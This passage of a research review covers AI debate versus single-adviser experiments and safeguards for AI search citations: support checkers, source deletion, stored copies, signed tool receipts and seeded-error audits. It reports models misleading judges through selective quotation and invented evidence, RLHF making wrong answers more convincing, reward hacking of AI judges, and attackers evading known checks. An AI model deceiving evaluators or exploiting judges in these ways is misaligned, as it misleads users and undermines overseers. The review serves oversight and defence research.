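In the experiment with human advisers, judges did better in debates even though they saw less of the source. Debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average, and consultancies 5.8%. But the single adviser in a consultancy could, if dishonest, avoid quoting the passage that mattered. Among the consultancies they analysed in which the judge answered wrongly, Michael and colleagues found that the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser in 52%, and Khan and colleagues found the same in 74%. Asking questions often didn't help. Khan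 and colleagues explain that a judge who sees no contrary evidence can't easily tell whether the adviser is hiding it or none exists.

Dishonest human advisers fooled judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges in 2023, and they were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). This weakness may not last. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate when a single adviser was made more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were.

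Verified quotations were important to these results. In a further test with AI judges, accuracy fell when advisers could argue but not quote, because the ones defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was highest when advisers could only quote. The arguments around the quotations therefore helped the dishonest side, which is a reason to show readers a source's words separately from the AI's commentary.

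The evidence for debate is mixed. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had already found no benefit from a round of arguments followed by a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Michael and colleagues added the single-adviser condition partway through their study, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled. Their error analysis also covers only about 25 mistakes of each kind.

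### Evaluators who have the passage but little time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that giving judges the whole source may not solve the problem of selective quotation. They trained a small Meta model with 7 billion parameters using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. They then gave 35 experienced readers a question, a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and the model's answer with its argument. The readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right.

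The training barely improved the model's accuracy, but it made wrong answers more convincing. Readers accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. When the reward was based on the preferences of chatbot users instead, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

The trained models invented evidence, including statistics, and chose fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Exact-match software could flag an invented quotation, but it would accept the misleading fragments. Even readers who tried to check these fragments against the passage had trouble with them.

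The study may not show what ordinary training does. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed its code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and the reward easy for the model to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They describe this counter-evidence as partial, but it casts doubt on the claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead. But whatever produced the misleading arguments, people accepted many of them even with the passage in front of them.

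### Later tests with stronger models

The models in these experiments are now old. Later studies have used better ones and moved from fictional stories to claims about the real world.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o that cited reference sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, which was wrong about half the time, accuracy barely changed (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

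That small average change hides two large ones. Combining the paper's subgroups gives these results for a single adviser:

| Adviser's position | Judges correct before | Judges correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 61% | 37% |

Judges followed the adviser whether it was right or wrong, and the wrong adviser's citations did not keep them from being misled. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly reports that when people had little confidence in their own view, AI models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths.

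In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, and gave the debaters no privileged source text. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with a single adviser it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. The direction matches the earlier studies, but judges still got more than four in ten answers wrong after a debate. The final scores also differ by only about 9 points. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and a gap that size between such small groups could be chance.

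Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. A company therefore can't assume that a cheaper model will judge a stronger one well.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. A patient using a chatbot, for example, normally hears no opposing argument. Real chatbots are usually wrong much less than half the time, so these experiments exaggerate how often a single adviser would mislead someone, but they are more informative about what happens when one does.

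Developers could also use opponents during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate made a model less likely to exploit flaws in an AI judge's scoring. Carro and colleagues caution that preventing debaters from exploiting the judge is still an open problem.

### What an opponent needs in order to help

An opponent can repair a selective quotation only if it can find what the adviser left out. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is wrong, and that a wrong answer always has a passage somewhere that exposes it. Suppose also that an opponent would find and quote that passage 80% of the time. If the opponent produces nothing, the chance that the adviser is wrong falls to

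(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

With a single adviser who never volunteers contrary evidence, the chance stays at 50%, because the judge would see none either way. It also stays at 50% if the opponent can read only the documents the adviser selected and the exposing passage is in another document.

Both debaters had the full story in the experiments by Michael and by Khan. To reproduce that in an AI search product, a company would have to give the opponent a record of everything the system retrieved, and preferably a search tool of its own. If the system had retrieved the FDA page and the juice seller's blog but quoted only the blog, an opponent with the record could quote the FDA's warning.

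An opponent with access to the source text may still choose quotations poorly. In the study by Khan and colleagues, judges were wrong in 12% of debates. The honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of these errors, or about 8% of all debates.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the benefit in the early experiments came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking, because debate helped less when judges could see the passage. An opponent must retrieve evidence to counter selective quotation, so the early results still apply to that problem. They are weaker evidence that debate helps a judge who already has all the relevant text.

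Elasky and colleagues studied that situation with AI judges on code and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where it cut the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking once it had the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues treat these differences as a hypothesis about why the critic helped only in some pairings, since five pairings are too few to establish it.

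Human judges also have to weigh what both sides show them. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the debates they got wrong. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested debates in which one debater's case exploited a common bias in human reasoning. Judges who based their decision on inconsistencies in the debate sided with that debater in only 2 of 8 cases, compared with 119 of 188 (63%) for the other judges. Eight cases are too few to show that looking for inconsistencies protects people, but the larger group shows that hearing both sides often isn't enough.

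AI judges may need a way to report that a quotation is accurate but misleading. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave AI judges a verdict for conflicting evidence, which also covered claims that are literally true but leave out context that would change the impression they give. The judges used it less often than they should have. With a tool that offers only "supported" and "unsupported", they could not report the problem at all.

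Finally, the source has to be reliable. In the reading experiments, the questions were about a story's plot, so nothing outside the story could make an answer wrong. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can give the judge verified evidence, and they expect useful versions of debate to quote trusted sources or data. On the open web, exact-match software would verify a quotation even if an adversary had planted the sentence. An opponent who could read only the Reddit thread recommending the non-existent restaurant near Austin might find nothing in it to quote against the recommendation. With its own search tool, the opponent could look for the restaurant's address or independent reviews and report that it had found none. The judge would then have to weigh a verified quotation against a report of a failed search, which exact-match software can't verify.

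## Which safeguards hold when the attacker knows them

Exact-match software can confirm that a quotation appears in its source, but not that it should be believed. Other safeguards check other steps between the source and the action based on it, and an attacker who knows which checks a system runs can choose an attack that none of them detects. For example, blocking user-edited sites still works after attackers learn about it, but only for sites on the blocklist.

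### Checking support with software

A support checker splits an answer into claims and uses a model to check whether the passage cited for each claim supports it. This can catch a wrong answer that cites a trusted page, but it requires extra model calls for every answer.

Current models are good at judging whether a citation is correct when they have the right passage. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,453 research-style citations, about two thirds of them faulty. Every model got at least 93% right when scored only on whether a citation was correct. But 431 of the faulty citations were of the easiest kind, where the passage contained nothing to support the claim. The models were much worse at identifying subtler faults, such as a claim that is broader than its source. They also tended to correct a wrong name in their reasoning before judging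 the citation, which could hide an error such as confusing simvastatin with fexofenadine. The researchers created most of the faults by altering correct citations, and they caution that natural errors may follow a different pattern.

Software and people don't always agree on whether a source supports a claim. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports 93% agreement on a random sample of claims from AI search answers. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), GPT-4o matched human judges only 56% of the time when the judges worked from scratch, and 72% when they edited existing judgements. Most of the disagreements concerned partial support. A second person who reviewed the disputed cases agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first judge, so some of the errors were the first judge's.

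False alarms can make a citation checker unusable. In *CiteShade*, Guo tested one that rejected 59% of citations in answers that nobody had attacked. Many of the rejected sentences only stated where information came from, so they contained no claim to check. Attackers could exploit a checker that skipped such sentences.

The problem gets worse when faults are rare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested software that looks for invented or inaccurate references. The software checks details such as titles and authors, not whether a source supports a claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, caught 48% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 5% of sound ones. At those rates, if 2% of 10,000 references were faulty, it would catch about 95 and wrongly flag 490, so about five in six flags would be false.

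Database searches raised GPT-5.1's detection rate from 84% to 97%, but they also raised its false alarm rate from 41% to 48%, because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. A rule-based program that passed only uncertain cases to a model had a 99% detection rate and a false alarm rate under 4%. The researchers developed that program alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper limit.

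An attacker who plants a source defeats a support checker completely, because the planted page does contain the claim. Automated fact-checkers that search for their own evidence are also vulnerable. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) found that these systems lose accuracy when attackers contaminate the documents being searched.

### Deleting a source and asking again

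*Source deletion* tests which sources influenced an answer. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, describe a version that works like this:

1. The model answers the question with all the retrieved sources.
2. Software removes one source and asks the question again.
3. It measures how much the answer changed, then puts the source back.
4. It repeats this for every source.
5. It compares the influential sources with the cited ones.

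*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives a simple formula for a source's influence:

influence of source *i* = log P(answer | question, all sources) − log P(answer | question, all sources except *i*)

A large positive number means that the answer becomes much less likely without the source. Suppose a chatbot retrieves three sources, claims that grapefruit juice is safe with simvastatin, and cites the FDA page. The probabilities here are invented:

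| Source removed | Probability of the same answer | Influence (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | |
| FDA page (cited) | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Pharmacy leaflet | 0.84 | −0.05 |
| Juice seller's blog | 0.05 | 2.77 |

The answer depended on the blog, and the cited FDA page had almost no effect on it. A support checker could also find that the FDA page doesn't support the claim, but it couldn't identify the blog as the cause.

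Guo's defence uses a related measure, which compares the model's probabilities for all possible answers:

influence of source *i* = KL( P(· | question, all sources) ‖ P(· | question, all sources except *i*) )

KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the chatbot could answer only "safe" or "unsafe", the blog would score 1.91 and the FDA page 0.001. The defence subtracts the cited source's score from the highest score and flags the answer if the gap exceeds a threshold. It then deletes the most influential source and reruns the query, which restored the correct answer in about 40% of flagged cases.

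Guo tested the defence against several kinds of attack in which a wrong answer cites a trusted source. When the attack gave the model explicit instructions, the defence caught 10 of 13 successful attacks (77%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 92%) and had a false-positive rate of 6%. When the attacker's source read like ordinary reference text, it caught only 6 of 13 (46%, with an interval of roughly 23% to 71%) and had a false-positive rate of 15%. Each test used only 100 questions. In seven of the 13 attacks that used ordinary-looking text, the cited source was also the most influential one, so there was no gap between citation and influence for the defence to detect.

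The defence also transferred poorly to models whose ordinary citations were weakly grounded. Depending on the threshold, it either caught no attacks on those models or raised false alarms on 28% to 45% of answers. When the attacker knew about the defence, successful attacks against it rose from 7 to 12 per 100 questions, nearly the 13 that the original attack achieved with no defence.

Deletion also takes a lot of computation. Testing ten sources requires about 11 runs of the model, and Faizan and Alharthi turned the test off for their main evaluation of 7,405 questions. Their setup didn't provide the model's probabilities, so their software compares the words and citations in the answers with and without each source. It labels a source influential if its score is at least the median for that question. About half the sources pass by design, so finding that some of them are uncited is weak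 evidence of a problem.

An answer can also change by chance between runs. To account for this, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed 1,303 news articles, one at a time, from a forecasting model's input and compared the effects with the variation between runs on the same input.

When several sources state the same fact, deleting one may not change the answer. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on documents that stated a fact more than once. Between 41% and 56% of correct answers stayed correct when the researchers hid the officially marked passage but were no longer correct when they hid every copy, though these figures come from only 25 to 32 answers per model. An attacker who planted a claim on several pages would benefit from the same effect. Testing every combination of sources can reveal such overlap, but *MaxShapley* (2025)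 notes that an exact calculation needs all 2^*m* subsets of *m* sources, which is 1,024 for ten sources.

Source deletion therefore suits an investigation of a suspicious answer better than routine checks on every answer.

### Keeping a copy of what the model read

An investigator needs the text the model received, which may differ from what the page shows later. The system can save every document it retrieves, with the time and a hash that would reveal later changes. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) used hashes this way to check whether cited pages had changed between daily samples.

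Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, shows that revisiting a cited page can mislead. Web servers send a success code when they deliver a page, but 20.9% of the successful downloads in this study lacked the page's main content. Some contained only a loading screen, a bot check or an error message. When Zhang relied on the success code to check an older set of expert-checked claims, 21.9% of the citations appeared to have silently drifted from their sources. Excluding the unusable downloads reduced that figure to 5.8%.

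An AI system can also cite a page after receiving only a loading screen. A stored copy of what it received would expose that. Simple checks, such as measuring the length of the text, caught 86% of unusable downloads in a reviewed sample, with about 5% false alarms. Loading pages in a full browser recovered some missing content but took about 12 times as long.

Real changes are also common. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites earlier research in which more than 75% of scholarly references to web content pointed to material that had since changed. It also describes Robust Links, a method that archives a page when someone cites it.

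Public archives can't fully replace the operator's own copies. *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's* (Lozo, 2026) reports that major outlets have blocked the Wayback Machine, the archive's public collection of saved pages. Internet Archive's *FAQ* (2026) lists a report that more than 340 local news outlets limit the archive's access. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* classifies a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine has no copy. If a newspaper that blocks the archive deletes a real article, this test could wrongly classify the link as invented.

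Sometimes nobody can judge a citation without a stored copy of the source. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes a citation to an official science source whose website went offline before the researchers could read it.

Stored copies of retrieved pages remain useful when attackers know about them. They preserve a planted page after its author deletes it, and they can reveal that a website sent AI systems different text from what it showed people. If the system stores everything it retrieves, the copies also reveal sources it didn't cite. But they can't show that a planted claim is false, or recover a page the system never found.

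The operator could still alter its own records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an invented case in which a company signs its agent's log and links each entry to the previous one. No outsider holds a checkpoint, so the company could rewrite the whole log and sign it again. The investigator also consults a separate email gateway, which records what the agent sent. An AI search company could get similar protection by regularly giving an outside body a hash of its log.

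The main drawbacks of storing copies of other people's text are the space required and the privacy and copyright risks. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether access to stored copies helps readers catch deception.

### Source marks that the model can't write

A model can write "verified" in an answer as easily as any other word. To keep the model from imitating source marks, the application can draw them from its own records in a part of the screen where model-written text can't appear.

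*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents a system that could supply such marks. The application runs each search or other tool, then signs a record of the result with a key that the model never receives. After the model answers, software compares the answer with these records and assigns one of five labels, from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded". The comparison takes less than 15 milliseconds.

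Basu tested the system on 1,200 answers with deliberate errors and 600 without. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, with 4% false alarms. However, each of the six types of error had 200 examples, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six detection rates, which is 87%. The system did worst on errors involving sources that the model had never opened, catching 78% of them.

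A model without the key can't forge a record of a search that never happened. It can still mislead the system, because the software relies partly on the model to label which claims are its own inferences. Basu did not test a model trained to deceive the checker.

The mark could make a planted source more dangerous. If a search returns a false page, the signed record is still valid, and Basu acknowledges that an attacker's claim could appear as "Fully Verified". Readers may take such a label to mean more than it does. Warren and colleagues interviewed one chatbot user who took high confidence to mean that the system had "double-checked" the answer. A label such as "These words appear on the linked page" would describe only what the software had tested.

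Warren and colleagues tested source and confidence labels but did not include forged ones. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people can tell a mark drawn by the application from an imitation in the model's text.

### Warning only when a check fails

An application can also show nothing when a source passes its checks and warn people when one fails. The bank experiment described earlier gives some reason to expect this to work better than a mark of approval. A full-page warning stopped about half the customers, while a missing padlock stopped none.

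People will heed the warnings only if they are right often enough. Suppose an attacker has corrupted 1% of 10,000 cited answers. At the rates *CiteShade* reports for attacks with explicit instructions, the system would issue 77 correct warnings and 594 false ones. At the rates for attacks that used ordinary-looking text, it would issue 46 correct warnings and 1,485 false ones. People would probably learn to ignore the warnings in either case. Warnings make more sense for faults that have few innocent explanations, such as a quotation that doesn't appear in the stored copy of its source.

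An attacker who knows the rules can avoid triggering a warning, or trigger one to discredit an honest source. Attackers can similarly make real photographs look synthetic. Overloading the checker could stop it from issuing warnings, so the display needs a "not checked" state as well as a warning.

Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain parts of an AI answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. Some of their interviewees said a low-confidence label would help them decide how much to check. This evidence concerns the model's uncertainty. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested failure-only warnings on forged AI citations.

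### Someone to read the reports

A reader who notices a false source needs somewhere to report it, and whoever receives the report needs the power to act. Staff could compare the answer with the stored copy, remove a planted page from the system's sources and alert people who had already seen the false answer.

The closest recent evidence comes from *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), which starts with a wrong answer that a user has reported and tries to trace it to the planted text. Two existing tracing methods did poorly under attack, with false-positive and false-negative rates both above 23% for ContextCite and both above 29% for AttriBoT. The paper's own method did better, but it too needs someone to notice the wrong answer first.

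Attackers can misuse a reporting route by filing false complaints against honest sources or by burying real reports. A complaint should therefore lead to a review, not automatic removal. Kim and colleagues give similar advice about automated flags in *HALLMARK*, because each flag accuses a named author.

WebGPT's contractors spent roughly five minutes on each answer they compared. At that pace, staff would need about 56 hours to review the 671 warnings in the better case above, of which only 77 were correct.

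A correction also has to reach every display that people use, which is why the proposed fixes to C2PA include mandatory checks for revoked certificates. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how quickly AI companies act on reports of false citations.

### Testing the whole channel with seeded errors

If nobody reports a bad source, the sources may all be sound, or people may be missing the faults. A *seeded-error audit* can distinguish these possibilities by adding faults that the auditor already knows about:

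1. The auditor prepares answers that cite bad sources and others that omit a source the reader needed to see.
2. The auditor mixes them with sound answers in a private copy of the product.
3. People who have agreed to take part use the normal display and reporting route.
4. The auditor records which faults they report, how long each report takes and how often they report a sound answer.
5. The auditor reveals every fault before anyone can act on it outside the test.

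Suppose a hospital runs this audit with its pharmacists, using 600 answers. The results are invented:

| Type of answer | Number | Reported | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad source | 150 | 90 | 60% | 52.0% to 67.5% |
| Missing source | 150 | 12 | 8% | 4.6% to 13.5% |
| Sound (false alarms) | 300 | 15 | 5% | 3.1% to 8.1% |

The table uses Wilson intervals, as Yuan and colleagues did for their estimates of how often documents repeat a fact. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of answers and *z* is 1.96, the interval is

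[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The hospital could conclude that its pharmacists catch more than half of bad sources like the ones in the test, but very few missing sources. Averaging the two detection rates to get 34% would hide that difference. The auditor would need about 369 bad sources (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05²) to narrow the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate to about ±5 percentage points.

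The measure of reporting time should account for the faults that nobody reported. Suppose the 90 reports of bad sources had a median time of two hours. That figure leaves out the 60 faults that people missed, so it makes the channel look faster than it was. A better measure is the share of all 150 faults that someone reported before the patient's next dose. For the missing sources, the audit can't give a median time for all 150 faults, because people reported only 12.

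The intervals assume that each answer is an independent test. If ten pharmacists split the 600 answers evenly, one careless pharmacist could affect 60 results, and the true uncertainty would be larger. Zhang handled a similar problem by resampling whole websites instead of single pages. The auditor could resample pharmacists the same way, though ten is a small number for this.

Half the answers in this example are faulty, so the pharmacists would probably be more alert than usual. If a more realistic 2% were faulty, the hospital would need 15,000 answers to include 300 faults, which might take months of ordinary work.

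Researchers already use seeded errors in software testing, as Basu did. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used them to measure how well and how quickly people report both bad and missing sources in AI answers.

An audit also can't measure attacks its author didn't think of. Young and colleagues recommend continuous *red-teaming* of media credentials, in which testers look for weaknesses as an attacker would. An auditor could do the same for citations by asking people who know the current safeguards to design new faults for each round, and keeping those faults secret until the round ends.
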